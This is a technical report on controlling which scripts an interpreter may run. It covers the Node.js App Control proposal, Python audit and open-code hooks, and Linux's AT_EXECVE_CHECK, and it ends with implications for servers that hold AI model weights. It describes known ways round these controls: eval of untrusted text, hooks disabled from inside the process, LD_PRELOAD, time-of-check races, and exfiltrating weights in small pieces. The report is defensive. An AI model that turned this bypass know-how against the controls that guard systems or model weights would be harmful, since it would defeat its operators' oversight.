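The Node.js request is GitHub pull request 54364, a change proposed to the project's developers in August 2024. In *src*, rdw-msft (2024) explained that the change would stop some flaws in web applications from becoming much worse. For example, a flaw might let an attacker write files to a server but not run anything. The attacker could then overwrite one of the application's own modules, and Node.js would run the attacker's code the next time it loaded that module. With the proposed check, Node.js would refuse to load the altered file because it no longer matched its signature.

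The check works as follows.

1. The administrator turns on a setting called EnforceCodeIntegrity in the App Control policy.
2. Node.js reads the setting through WLDP when it starts. If the setting is off, Node.js behaves as it always has.
3. When a program loads a module, Node.js submits the file to WldpCanExecuteFile, the function that recent versions of PowerShell use.
4. Node.js loads the module if the policy approves it, and otherwise stops with an error.

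The proposal covers JavaScript files, JSON data files and compiled add-ons. Node.js has nothing like Constrained Language Mode, so an approved module gets all of Node.js's abilities and an unapproved one does not run. In this respect, Node.js would behave more like wscript.exe than PowerShell.

A second setting, DisableInteractiveMode, stops users from typing code at a Node.js prompt or passing it with the `-e` or `--eval` command-line option. The original proposal used one setting for everything. Separate settings let an administrator check modules while leaving the prompt available, but a user could then type code that the module check would have blocked. The proposed documentation lists no restriction on code that another program pipes into Node.js.

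In an early review of rdw-msft's code, Rafael Gonzaga of the Node.js security team asked for the feature to be off by default and enabled by either a start-up flag or a compile-time option. A policy setting also leaves the feature off by default, and it is harder to evade than a start-up flag, which the person starting Node.js could leave out.

### Signed catalogues

The publisher of a Node.js application would approve its files with a catalogue, a separate file that lists their names and hashes. The publisher generates the catalogue with one PowerShell command and signs it with another. The administrator then installs it on the machine that runs the application, and the policy has to trust the signing certificate. This saves the administrator from writing a hash rule for every file.

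Node.js' *Code Integrity*, the documentation proposed with the change, tells publishers to generate the catalogue from the exact files they intend to ship. Many publishers minify their JavaScript (remove spaces and shorten names), and a catalogue made before that step would contain the wrong hashes. Every update would also need a new catalogue. If an application included hundreds of packages by other authors, the catalogue would have to cover all their files, so the publisher would be vouching for a great deal of code it did not write.

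### Text that an approved module evaluates

One reviewer asked whether the change blocked JavaScript's `eval` function, which runs text as code, or two similar features, `new Function` and `new ShadowRealm`. A line that reports "eval" as blocked by policy prompted the question. That line is in the Node.js code that handles the `--eval` command-line option, so an approved module could still call the `eval` function.

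The documentation leaves it to application developers to avoid `eval` and to load modules only by the standard methods. If an approved application passes text from a web request to `eval`, an attacker can supply code that does anything the application can do, and App Control has no file to check. PowerShell handles the same situation better because it restricts any text passed to `Invoke-Expression`.

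The Node.js project describes the feature as an "additional safety belt, not a strict security boundary". Its threat model, which defines the attacks it commits to preventing, treats any code that Node.js runs as trusted. A way to bypass the check would therefore probably not count as a vulnerability in Node.js, whereas Microsoft commits to fixing serious flaws in App Control.

### Where the request stands

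The proposal seemed close to acceptance in mid-2025. Michael Dawson, another Node.js developer, approved rdw-msft's code with a few suggestions, and Gonzaga asked for wider review because the change mattered to Windows users. The OpenJS Foundation's *OpenJS Security Checkpoint 2025 So Far* (2025) listed a review of App Control support among the project's security work for June.

Gonzaga then tried the feature on a Windows machine, using Microsoft's policy wizard, and found it hard to set up. The engineer promised a step-by-step guide. On 6 November 2025, Node.js (2025) recorded in security meeting minutes that the request had time-of-check to time-of-use problems and that the team had dropped it from the agenda as stale.

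The minutes do not describe the problems, but an early version of the code had an obvious one. It checked a file by name and then read it in a separate step, so someone could substitute a different file in between. In the April 2026 version, the two main module loaders prevent this by opening the file once, submitting the open file for checking and then reading from it. Someone might still be able to change the file's contents between the check and the read.

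The April 2026 code also had simpler faults. In one loader, the non-Windows branch used a variable that only the Windows branch defined, which would apparently stop some modules from loading on Linux and macOS. The other loader never closed the files it checked, because the line that closes them was disabled. The engineer had said from the start that the code probably had gaps and had asked for help from people who knew the module loaders better.

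The pull request was still open in April 2026. Microsoft's interface can accept requests from Node.js, but Node.js will not make any until the project merges this change or a similar one.

### Audit hooks in Python 3.8

Python's developers accepted a more general design, which Dower proposed in PEP 578. It defines points at which Python reports what it is about to do, and lets an administrator attach a function, called an audit hook, that receives the report. The proposal does not add any policy to Python.

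Each report, or event, has a name and a fixed set of arguments. When a program opens a network connection, for example, Python calls every audit hook in turn with the event's name and the address. A hook can log the event and let the connection go ahead, raise an error to prevent the connection, or end the process.

Python's *Audit events table* lists the events for the interpreter and its standard library. They include some surprisingly ordinary operations, such as asking the user for input. These are among the more useful for security:

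| Event | When Python raises it |
|---|---|
| `import` | A program asks for a module |
| `open` | A program is about to open a file |
| `compile` | Python is about to turn text into code that it can run |
| `exec` | Python is about to run compiled code at a program's explicit request |
| `pickle.find_class` | A stored object (a pickle) refers to a function or class |
| `ctypes.dlopen` | A program loads a compiled library through ctypes, a module that can also read and change memory |
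| `sys.addaudithook` | Someone tries to add another audit hook |

In CPython, the standard C implementation of Python, an administrator can write a hook in C and attach it before any Python code runs. This hook applies to the whole process. A program can also add a hook with one line of Python, but that hook starts late and covers only the current interpreter (one process can contain several). In a 2019 conference talk, *Auditing hooks and security transparency for CPython*, Dower and Heimes described the C version as faster and hard to bypass, but said it requires a custom build of Python.

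Nobody can remove or replace a hook once it is in place. If Python offered a function for removing hooks, malicious code would call it first. Dower rejected a separate auditing module for a similar reason. A single line in one of the small configuration files that Python reads at startup could have replaced the module with a version that did nothing. The functions are in `sys` instead, a core module that is much harder to counterfeit without breaking the program. According to Edge, the proposal also kept the list of hooks at a memory address that Python code cannot easily work out.

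Dower also rejected a flag that would have told programs whether auditing was on. Legitimate programs have no reason to behave differently under audit, and leaving the flag out makes it harder for an intruder to detect auditing. He accepted that this was security by obscurity, but considered it a reasonable first step when other protections exist.

Python reports these events whether or not anyone has attached a hook, so reporting them had to add little overhead. On Python's standard set of benchmarks, the great majority of results fell between 1.05 times faster and 1.05 times slower than before. Adding work cannot make a program faster, so most of that variation is probably noise. But the tests ran with no hooks attached. A hook that logged every file access would slow programs down more, and Dower left that slowdown out because an administrator who adds a hook has chosen to accept it.

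### The open-code hook

PEP 578 also added a second kind of hook, which comes closer to application control. Python opens code files with `open_code` and data files with the ordinary `open`. Without a hook, the two do the same thing. Having separate functions shows whether a program is opening a file to run it, which is information the kernel lacks.

An administrator can attach one function, the open-code hook, to `open_code`, and only from C. Any attempt to attach a second fails. The hook receives the file's full path and must return the file's contents or raise an error. It might compare the file's hash with a list, verify a signature or check the file's permissions. Because the hook can read the whole file into memory and return that copy, Python can run exactly the text that the hook checked. This avoids the time-of-check to time-of-use problem in the Node.js proposal.

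Python does not use `open_code` for pickles or for data formats such as XML and YAML. Code that runs while a program loads one of these files is normally an attack, so Dower wanted separate audit events for it. If any part of the standard library opens code without `open_code`, that is supposed to be treated as a bug, because the hook would not check the file.

### One approved file and one string

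Suppose an organisation has built Python with both kinds of hook and keeps a list of hashes for its approved files. An approved program contains the line `import report`, and the hash of report.py is on the list. Python handles the line in four steps.

1. *import*. Python raises the `import` event with the name "report". It has not yet looked for the file, so the audit hook can record the name but cannot tell which report.py will run.
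2. *open_code*. Python searches its folders, finds report.py and passes the path to the open-code hook. The hook reads the file, finds its hash on the list and returns the contents. If an attacker had put another report.py in a folder that Python searches earlier, the hook would have refused it.
3. *compile*. Python raises the `compile` event with the text and the filename, then translates the text into bytecode, the compact form that the interpreter runs.
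4. *exec*. Python raises the `exec` event and runs the bytecode. When the program later calls functions from report.py, Python raises no further `exec` events for them.

Python often saves bytecode so that it doesn't have to compile the source again. When Python loads the saved bytecode, the open-code hook receives that file, and there may be no `compile` event. An organisation that approves only source files has to forbid saved bytecode or approve it separately.

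If the same program downloads text and passes it to the function `exec`, there is no code file to open, so Python never calls `open_code` and the list of hashes is not used. The first event the audit hook receives about the code is `compile`, which contains the text, followed by `exec`. Dower and Heimes showed the same sequence for code given on the command line. They traced a Python process that ran only `pass`, an instruction that does nothing, and the trace ended with an event for the command, then `compile`, then `exec`.

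| Route into Python | Does the open-code hook run? | Audit events |
|---|---|---|
| Imported source file | Yes | `import`, `compile`, `exec` |
| Text passed to `exec` | No | `compile`, `exec` |
| Code on the command line | No | `cpython.run_command`, `compile`, `exec` |
| Pickle file | No | `pickle.find_class`, if the pickle refers to a function or class |
| Library loaded through ctypes | No | `ctypes.dlopen` |

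Through the `compile` event, an audit hook receives the text after any disguise has been removed, as AMSI does when it scans PowerShell. The hook could send the text to AMSI or refuse any text that does not come from an approved file. Refusing is stricter, but it would also stop ordinary software that generates code as it runs, so the organisation would first have to find out which of its programs do this.

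### spython, a restricted way to start Python

An administrator who has only the hooks still has a lot to design. PEP 551, the earlier proposal, describes how to put them together. Dower recommends keeping the usual python.exe off production machines, because it accepts code from the command line and from other programs and has no hooks attached. The proposal describes a restricted program called spython to replace it.

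Users must give spython a script file and cannot put options before it, so they cannot pass code on the command line. The program ignores Python's environment variables because an intruder might have changed them. It attaches a C audit hook before the interpreter starts, sends every event to a log that the operating system manages, and blocks attempts to add more hooks. Its open-code hook accepts only .py files, so saved bytecode does not load. Pickles cannot refer to functions or classes in the usual way.

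As an example of the compromise Dower had in mind, spython blocks `os.system` but allows `subprocess.Popen`, although both are common ways to run a command through the system's shell in Python. An attacker who can make a running program call one function with one string can do a lot with `os.system`, and well-written production software rarely needs it. Many legitimate programs depend on `subprocess.Popen`, so spython allows it and relies on the log.

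The proposal owes a good deal to PowerShell, which Dower cites as a scripting engine that had already addressed these problems. Dower also thanks Lee Holmes, who worked on PowerShell's security at Microsoft. Microsoft had also been changing its internal copies of Python. In a message that Edge quotes, Dower describes logging each piece of code when Python compiles it and preventing unsigned code from loading. These measures correspond roughly to PowerShell's script block logging and script enforcement. PEP 551 lists script block logging, Device Guard and AMSI among the Windows features that administrators could connect to Python through the hooks.

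In 2019, Dower and Heimes showed how this might work on Windows. Their version of spython wrote Python's events to the Windows event log and checked each source file against a signed catalogue, since a .py file cannot contain a Windows signature. It used WinVerifyTrust, the function Windows uses to validate signed scripts. Python's standard Windows installers already included a catalogue for the files that were not compiled programs, so an organisation needed new catalogues only for its own code and any packages it added.

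They also built a simple version for Linux that stored each file's hash in an extended attribute, a small label the file system keeps with the file. In their demonstration, spython would not start at first because the hash of one standard module did not match its label. It ran normally after an administrator relabelled the files. A file's owner can normally change such a label, so the two developers recommended signing the hashes or storing them where ordinary users cannot write.

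### Detection before prevention

PEP 551 treats preventing malicious use as valuable, detecting it as more important, and detecting attempts to avoid detection as most important. Dower argues that a blocked intruder will look for another method, perhaps one that nobody is monitoring. Under the proposal, administrators should therefore allow most operations that could ever occur in normal use. A hook that blocks an operation should log it first.

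Missing events in the log can also be a sign of tampering. Importing a module usually produces an `import` event, a call to the open-code hook and a `compile` event. An `import` event without a `compile` event may mean that an attacker has interfered with the import system, although saved bytecode can produce the same pattern where an organisation allows it.

Prioritizing detection makes sense against the intruders Dower describes, who spread through a network and extract data over a long period. It is less useful against an attacker who needs only a few minutes, because the defender may not read the log until after the attacker has taken the data. PEP 551 does not rule out prevention in such cases. Against untrusted code, Dower's first choice is to approve trusted code in advance, for instance by signing it, and the second is to scan for known malware. Microsoft combines these two methods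 in App Control and AMSI.

Dower later split the work in two. The hooks went into PEP 578 and became part of Python, while PEP 551 became a guide for administrators and was eventually withdrawn. Its page now advises readers to consult their own security experts. Python's official downloads were never going to include spython, and PEP 551 describes the published code as an example. Heimes still hoped to provide something similar, and Heimes (2020) told Linux developers of plans for a restricted Python that would refuse code piped in or given on the command line and limit where imports could come from.

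### Why Python has no constrained mode

PEP 551 tells administrators not to attempt a sandbox inside Python that limits untrusted code to a safe part of the language, because earlier attempts had failed. Yet Constrained Language Mode restricts PowerShell in a way that looks similar, and Microsoft has kept it working for more than a decade.

According to Dower, Python itself needs the dangerous features. For example, a sandbox would have to stop untrusted code from compiling text, but Python compiles text whenever it imports a source file, so removing the ability altogether breaks imports. If Python keeps the ability for its own use, untrusted code has too many indirect ways to reach it.

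The list of audit events suggests some of those ways. A Python program can examine the functions that called it, create code objects directly and replace the methods of existing types. It can also change most of the import system. PEP 551 warns that a program can easily avoid the open-code hook by replacing part of that system, and recommends an audit hook to detect the change.

PowerShell was easier to constrain because constrained scripts can do useful work through cmdlets, and PowerShell tracks which code runs in which mode. Python runs trusted library code and untrusted scripts in the same interpreter with the same powers, and it has no comparable record of which functions to trust.

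Constrained Language Mode permits a short list of types and blocks the rest, whereas Python's audit hooks can block only the operations for which Python raises an event. Python developer Victor Stinner (vstinner, 2021) called this whack-a-mole, because an attacker could use any operation the developers had forgotten. He did not object to the hooks themselves, but wanted a clear warning in the documentation against using them to build a sandbox.

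Constrained Language Mode has a different goal from the failed attempts to sandbox Python. It lets a script access the user's files, which people would normally expect a Python sandbox to protect. Microsoft also had the resources to keep repairing the mode, and it accepted that many existing scripts would break. A version of Python limited to a hundred or so types probably couldn't run most of the packages that make people choose Python.

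Dower's argument does not rule out a simpler kind of control, refusing to start unapproved files, because this does not require Python to run them safely. PEP 551 recommends either this control or running unrestricted Python in an environment at least as isolated as a virtual machine. Python could therefore refuse unapproved scripts, as wscript.exe does, without solving the problem that made its sandboxes fail.

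### Can malicious code turn the hooks off?

A Python audit hook runs in the same process as the code it monitors, which is the weakness that attackers exploit in AMSI. Gregory P. Smith raised this within days of the audit hook proposal's first publication. Smith expected someone to write a small piece of code that would alter the interpreter's memory and disable all auditing, perhaps without producing any event. If attackers put that code at the start of every script, auditing would stop only attacks that predate it. Smith added that many machines have several interpreters, including copies of Python that the administrator does not control.

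Dower replied on 28 August 2017 that an attacker could alter the interpreter's memory, though Windows could be set to prevent it. The attacker's code should first have to do something very unusual, such as using ctypes, and Python would report that. Without such reporting, an attacker could alter Python undetected, so even one suspicious event was an improvement. Dower added that an organisation could go further than looking for known malicious code by keeping a signed catalogue of its own code and refusing to run anything else, so the attacker's script would never start.

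The reply is convincing about detection only if the event leaves the process before the attacker's next step and someone acts on it. PEP 551 therefore recommends copying logs to another machine as often as possible. The second part of the reply is stronger, but it relies on prevention, and a catalogue of approved files does not protect against an approved program passing an attacker's text to `exec`. The audit hook would have to stop that text at the `compile` event, before it ran.

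Dower conceded Smith's point about other interpreters. An unaudited copy of Python leaves an organisation as exposed as before, and the hooks help only administrators who control what is installed. In *exec* (2024), an exchange on a kernel mailing list, Dower similarly agreed that a proposed Linux check would not be effective if the machine had a Python interpreter that did not enforce it. On Windows, an App Control policy could approve spython.exe but not the ordinary python.exe.

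Python's developers later set out which bypasses they would treat as security problems. Dower (2021) said that hooks added after Python has started are for logging and debugging, so bypassing them is not a vulnerability. Nobody should be able to bypass a hook added before start-up without first triggering an event that gives warning, and Dower asked people to report any way of doing so. Heimes (2021) added that hooks may not run at certain moments, such as very late in the interpreter's shutdown. A change to Python's official documentation (*gh-87604*, 2022) added a warning that malicious code can trivially disable hooks added from Python.

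Some attacks begin outside the interpreter. Dower and Heimes listed LD_PRELOAD among the open problems for their Linux version. This environment variable makes Linux load a library of the user's choice into a program as it starts, before Python can report anything. They also listed a special file through which a process can change its own memory. They said in summary that "hooks provide transparency, not security", and they put audit hooks last on a checklist that began with security updates, limited user accounts and a firewall.

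### What CPython's developers will take on

PEP 578 deliberately does not include enforcement. When another developer asked which attacks the hooks were meant to address, Dower answered in March 2019 that users would have to decide for themselves, because they were too diverse for Python's developers to predict. A web company and a bank's trading desk, for example, might both want to control Python scripts but would forbid different operations.

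Built-in checks seemed possible at that time. Heimes had told Dower about early work on a way for interpreters to check files with the Linux kernel. Dower replied in April 2019 that using it in `open_code` by default, on systems that supported it, might be a good future opportunity.

Linux has since added such a check, and a newcomer to Python's source code proposed that CPython use it. The proposal, *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture) and Linux executability secure*, would make Python check its scripts and imports with the kernel and refuse command-line code where the system's settings required it. A respondent, apparently one of CPython's developers, recommended audit hooks and a custom build instead. The respondent did not think CPython could currently add the checks, because users would expect them to be complete and secure, which the project was "not staffed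 to promise". The developers would still add or repair audit hooks if any were missing.

This was one person's opinion on a forum, so it does not commit the project. The concern about staffing is reasonable, given how often Microsoft has had to repair PowerShell's restrictions. If CPython offered a mode that claimed to run only approved code, every overlooked way to bypass it through the large standard library could become a security flaw that someone had to fix quickly. Node.js's proposed documentation describes its check as a safety belt in an attempt to avoid the same obligation.

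The organisation that wants the control, or a company that supplies Python to it, must therefore do the work. The design keeps that work fairly small. Edge quotes Dower as aiming to let an organisation keep Python's standard library file, which contains the interpreter, and replace only the small program that starts it. The organisation can then take most security updates from the Python project unchanged. It still has to write the hooks in C, keep its catalogues current and test the result with each new version of Python. It also has no vendor to call when someone finds a way round these controls.

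## What does Linux offer an interpreter that wants to check a script?

Since version 6.14, released in early 2025, the Linux kernel has let an interpreter check whether a script may run. The interpreter opens the script and passes it to the kernel, which applies the same checks as if the user had started the script directly and returns the result without running anything. The interpreter itself must enforce the result, and few interpreters request the check.

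### How the check works

The interpreter makes the request by calling execveat, an existing kernel call for starting programs, with a new flag named AT_EXECVE_CHECK. Suppose again that hello.py is on a disk where the administrator has forbidden execution, and a user types `python hello.py`. A copy of Python that supported the check would do the following.

1. Python opens hello.py and receives a file descriptor, a number that refers to the open file. It is the Linux counterpart of a Windows handle.
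2. Python passes the descriptor to execveat with the new flag.
3. The kernel examines the file's permissions, the rules for that disk and the policies of any active security modules, which are optional parts of the kernel that restrict programs further. Here the disk forbids execution, so the kernel returns an error.
4. Python reads two settings of its own process to see whether it should enforce the result. It then either refuses to run hello.py or prints "hello" as before.

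The Linux kernel documentation recommends passing a descriptor instead of a path. A path would allow the same time-of-check to time-of-use flaw as PowerShell's older policy call, whereas a descriptor still refers to the original file if someone replaces the file at that path.

The kernel developer Theodore Ts'o asked why interpreters could not use the existing Linux calls that report a file's permissions. Mickaël Salaün, who wrote the new check, replied that those calls do not account for security modules' policies. An interpreter cannot use execveat without the flag either, because that would start the file. Salaün explains in the description of the change that `python script.sh` could then end up running the Bash shell, because many scripts begin with a line that names their interpreter.

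### The two process settings

Many Linux scripts lack execute permission because an interpreter only needs to read them. If a routine update made every interpreter refuse such files, many working systems would break. The kernel therefore provides two settings, both off by default, that interpreters can check to determine when to enforce restrictions.

When SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE is set, an interpreter should run a file only if it passes the check. When SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE is set, the interpreter should refuse typed commands and code on the command line, but it may still accept code from standard input if that input is a file that passes the check. Text piped from another program cannot pass because the kernel checks only regular files.

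| RESTRICT_FILE | DENY_INTERACTIVE | What the interpreter should do | Threat | Suitable machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Run all scripts and commands | None, since the administrator trusts everyone and everything | An ordinary computer, or one on trial before enforcement |
| On | Off | Refuse files that fail the check, but accept typed commands | A trusted user runs a malicious script by mistake | A workstation with partly restricted user sessions |
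| Off | On | Run all script files, but refuse typed commands | Someone gives arbitrary commands to a service | A server that verifies its scripts by other means but has not yet set their execute permissions |
| On | On | Refuse files that fail the check and all typed commands | An untrusted user tries to run a malicious script | A server whose services run only trusted scripts |

The combination in the second row does not stop a user from copying the text of a refused script and pasting it at the prompt, but it is useful against accidents, such as a command that runs every script in the temporary folder.

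Even with both settings off, an interpreter should request the check and ignore the result. The administrator can then use the kernel's audit records to prepare for enforcement, much as with App Control's audit mode on Windows.

According to *security* (Salaün, 2024), the change that added the settings, any process can turn them on without special privileges, and the processes it starts inherit them. The program that starts a server's services could therefore restrict those services without restricting administrators' sessions. Each setting also has a lock, which the kernel documentation recommends using everywhere except in test environments.

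The kernel does not enforce either setting. If an administrator turns on both for a service that uses an ordinary copy of Python, the service will still run any script. Developers who build interpreters for one hardened system can make them always enforce the check, whatever the settings.

### Where the policy comes from

The check contains no list of approved scripts. It reports what the machine's existing rules would allow, so its value depends on those rules.

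openEuler's *Protection for Interpreted Applications* shows the difference with two demonstrations. openEuler is a Linux distribution, a complete operating system built around the kernel, and its version of Bash can make the request. In the first demonstration, a user creates a script and Bash refuses to run it because it lacks execute permission. The user adds the permission with one command, and the script runs. A file's owner can normally do this, so execute permission is weak evidence that an administrator has approved anything.

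The second demonstration adds the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a kernel component that checks files against approved hashes. This time the script has execute permission, but Bash won't run it until someone adds its hash to a signed list. Bash makes the same request in both demonstrations, and only the policy differs.

IMA could already check a script when an interpreter read it, but it could not distinguish scripts from other files. Checking every read would also have covered configuration and temporary files, which change too often for anyone to approve their hashes in advance. The new request lets IMA identify the files that the interpreter is about to run. According to a comment in *ima*, the patch that connected IMA to the check, the interpreter is responsible for enforcement, unlike in the rest of IMA.

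Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE) is a security module that decides whether a file may run based on its origin. A typical rule allows execution only from a disk protected by dm-verity, a kernel feature that makes a disk read-only and verifies its contents against one signed hash, so an administrator can approve thousands of scripts with a single signature. A related feature, fs-verity, protects individual files.

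This approach is less flexible because changing one script means building and signing a new disk image. The Linux kernel documentation page *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* recommends IPE for machines with a fixed purpose, such as a firewall, whose owner supplies all the software. IPE is hard to use on a general-purpose system because most distributions sign their software packages but not the files inside them. It also cannot verify machine code that a program generates as it runs, or stop a malicious developer who has a valid signing certificate.

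Linux kernel 6.12 added IPE, which could not check scripts at first. In November 2025, Huang (2025), in *ipe*, still described it as able to check the interpreter but not what the interpreter ran. Huang's patches connected IPE to the new request, and the Linux 6.19 documentation includes the change.

### From O_MAYEXEC to Linux 6.14

The idea comes from CLIP OS, a hardened version of Linux developed by ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency. Vincent Strubel wrote a patch for it that added a flag called O_MAYEXEC. An interpreter used the flag when it opened a file to run, so that the kernel could refuse to open it. Salaün (2020) reported that the patch had been in use for more than 12 years. CLIP OS had its own modified copies of Bash, Perl, Java, Python and others, so the method had worked on a system whose developers controlled every interpreter.

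Salaün first proposed it for the main Linux kernel in December 2018, and it took six years and 23 versions to be accepted. Slides for a talk at the 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference list four earlier designs: the O_MAYEXEC flag, a flag for an existing permission check, a new system call, trusted_for, and a new mode for another permission check.

In the July 2024 version, the kernel would report whether it would execute a file, and separate process settings would specify how interpreters should respond. O_MAYEXEC had combined these two functions. Salaün later said that Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, had asked for a design that followed the kernel's existing rules for execution. One aim was to let organisations run the same copy of an interpreter strictly in one process and permissively in another, instead of maintaining a second, restricted copy.

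The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'AT_EXECVE_CHECK-v6.14-rc1'* adds the check, the settings and the IMA support, along with a toy interpreter that shows developers how to request the check.

### A race that remains

Passing a descriptor does not stop someone with write permission from changing the file's contents between the check and the read. The Node.js proposal has the same weakness. When a user starts a script directly, the kernel prevents this by blocking writes to the file during execution.

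Python would still be vulnerable if it copied the script into memory before having the kernel check the file. An attacker could put malicious text in the file, wait for Python to copy it and restore the approved text before the check. A Python open-code hook that hashes its own copy avoids this, but the kernel's check cannot because it examines the file on the disk.

*Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)* (Salaün, 22 August 2025) proposed a flag that would let an interpreter block writes to a script while using it. Christian Brauner, who maintains the kernel's file-handling code, rejected it. He objected that programs could use the flag to make arbitrary files unwritable, which would break other software, and he wanted the problem solved in the interpreters.

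It is not clear how an interpreter could make sure that a script doesn't change after the check. Aleksa Sarai suggested a private memory mapping, which makes a file's contents appear in a program's memory. Andy Lutomirski tried this and found that later changes to the file still showed up in the mapping.

Lutomirski also doubted that any sensible policy needed the flag. Nobody can change a script on a read-only disk. If the policy only requires the script to be on a disk that permits execution, a changed script still satisfies it. The strongest case for the flag seems to be a policy based on hashes, because it approves particular contents. Sarai expected anyone who needed that much assurance to use dm-verity or fs-verity, which prevent changes to the files. Roberto Sassu, who works on IMA, added that IMA could record a suspicious write, which would let another machine detect the attack later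 but would not stop it. IMA would need an extra check to do this for scripts.

Within a week, Salaün described the proposal as abandoned. The documentation for Linux kernel 7.2, from 2026, does not mention the flag. The practical remedy is to store scripts where neither the accounts that run them nor any account an attacker might control can write.

### Who uses the check

As of late 2026, openEuler appears to be the only distribution that documents interpreters using the check. It supports the check in Bash and a version of Java, but not in Python. The check is off by default in both, and an administrator turns it on with kernel start-up options that the interpreters read, instead of with the two process settings. The Java version must be compiled from source. openEuler adopted a draft of the check under its earlier name, AT_CHECK, and added it to kernel 6.6. In *Script execution control*,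 Gu, Cook and colleagues also adapted it for kernel 5.10.

openEuler's instructions show how much preparation enforcement can take. Before turning on the check for Bash, the administrator gives execute permission to every shell script on the machine. This keeps the system working, but it also approves any malicious script that is already there. With the Java check on, the compiler failed at first because one of its own library files lacked the permission. In the mailing-list exchange *exec*, Florian Weimer raised a similar difficulty, that some distributions no longer set execute permissions as the check would require.

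Microsoft's locked-down Linux system for running containers (packaged applications) could use the check. It stores its system software on a dm-verity disk and uses IPE to block other programs. In *Azure Linux with OS Guard*, Weston and Huruli (2025) wrote that changes to support script checks in interpreters such as Bash and Python were being added to the public projects. Microsoft later documented only that IPE restricts compiled programs.

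Standard Python does not make the request, and a respondent to the proposal for CPython recommended audit hooks instead. An organisation that builds its own Python could make the request from the open-code hook, and Salaün's patches link to a trial version for spython. *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)* found no progress in other interpreters beyond an open request for Perl. ChromeOS, Google's operating system for laptops, has a similar restriction, but its change to the system's C library checks only whether the disk permits execution and does not involve the kernel's security modules.

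### How the design compares with Windows

AT_EXECVE_CHECK depends on the interpreter's cooperation, as WldpCanExecuteFile does on Windows, but Linux has no equivalent of the "require sandbox" result. The kernel only allows or refuses a script, and it defines no restricted form of Python or Bash. If an administrator forgets to approve a simple file-copying script, it will fail under enforcement, whereas in PowerShell it would probably still work. But a refused script cannot exploit flaws in a restricted language, and Microsoft has repeatedly had to fix such flaws.

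A Windows host also identifies itself when it submits a script, but the Linux request does not include the language the interpreter will use to read the file. Lutomirski considered this a possible fundamental flaw, because someone might bypass a policy by running an approved Python script with Bash. Salaün replied that the request only checks whether the kernel would execute the file. Most Python scripts would only produce errors in Bash, so this is probably hard to exploit.

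A larger gap is that the Linux check accepts only files, while the Windows interface can verify code that is not in a file. Salaün argues that an attacker who can create code in memory must already be running code on the machine, when it is too late for script control to help. That is true of many attacks, but not when an approved Python program passes text from a web request to `exec`. The attacker has no code running until the program runs that text, and the Linux check does not cover it.

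## What does this suggest for Python on hosts that hold frontier model weights?

Python is much easier to control on a server that runs a finished model than on a machine where researchers train one. An organisation can know all of the server's code in advance, approve it and block everything else. Research code may change several times a day, so a list of approved scripts would either delay the work or fill with code that nobody has read properly. On research machines, isolation and limits on outgoing data will probably protect the weights better. These conclusions are inferred from experience with Windows. The published security requirements for AI developers support parts of them but barely cover scripts.

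### What the security levels require

The usual security scale comes from the US research organisation RAND (2024). It has five levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it. The top three are the most relevant to scripts.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main rules for code near the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups and insiders | Staff use reviewed functions, or run their own code with limited output or on an isolated network |
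| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Only trusted applications run on devices with access, and only audited, signed code decrypts the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The SL4 rules apply, with much stricter isolation |

At SL3, staff cannot read the weights directly. They can use functions that the security team has reviewed, run any code in an environment that strictly limits its output, or work freely on an isolated network in a room where nobody can bring in or remove storage devices. The review has to consider repeated use, because a script could copy the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that returns one chosen weight. RAND adds that many existing tools fit none of these options because they give full access to the weights. They include popular software for debugging and for interpretability research,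 the study of how a model works internally.

SL4 adds strict allowlisting. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they depend on many other packages, and expects securing or replacing them to take very significant effort. An organisation may still approve an application without a satisfactory review if there is an important business need for it. A laboratory that depends on such a platform would probably use this exception, much as a software company may have to allow msbuild.exe.

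Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, set out draft requirements for the top level. They wrote the March 2026 draft for a non-profit task force that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It places every system with direct access to the weights in a Weight Enclave, an isolated part of a network that already has no outside connections. Three of the requirements affect Python:

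- *Approved software (CM-7(5)).* Only software on an approved list may run in the enclave. All code has to pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature first, and nobody may use an interactive coding environment there.
- *Signed accelerator code (SI-7(15)).* Accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of a model's arithmetic, must verify the signature on all the code they run.
- *Limited output (SC-7(10)).* Hardware must cap the rate at which data leaves the enclave.

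Thiergart and colleagues do not mention Python or interpreters. They reproduce a NIST text that says organisations may authorise software at several levels of detail, including individual scripts, but their own guidance on approved software does not mention scripts. An auditor could therefore accept a list that approves the Python interpreter as a single program. Judging by the Windows evidence, such a list would control very little, because Python would run any script. The draft's stated aim is that only vetted code should have direct access to the model. This implies that the list must cover scripts too, though Thiergart and colleagues do not say so.

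The accelerator rule has a similar gap. A laboratory can sign each small program that runs on the chips, but Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, in which an attacker arranges individually approved operations so that together they leak data. In much machine-learning software, a Python script decides which operations run and in what order, so the laboratory still needs to control the script even if it signs every operation. The draft suggests that the chip's firmware could verify the order of operations, or that the laboratory could combine them into larger units that it has checked for leaks. Current accelerators have no mechanism against these attacks, and the draft leaves open whether one is feasible for training and inference (running a finished model).

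### What AI laboratories have published

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures introduced with Claude Opus 4, which include allowlisting programs on company devices. Anthropic presents allowlisting as a defence against less sophisticated malware on employees' computers, but does not state whether it also applies to scripts or to the servers that hold weights. If it works like most program allowlisting, an approved copy of Python could still run an unapproved script.

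To protect the weights themselves, Anthropic emphasises other measures. An employee who needs access has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Anthropic has also begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. It expects the limits to become low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to copy a model before someone noticed.

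Anthropic designed these protections mainly against criminals, corporate spies and insiders without access to systems that process weights. Their scope excludes state attackers who specifically target the company and insiders who have such access or can request it. Those insiders are the people best placed to run their own Python scripts on hosts that hold the weights.

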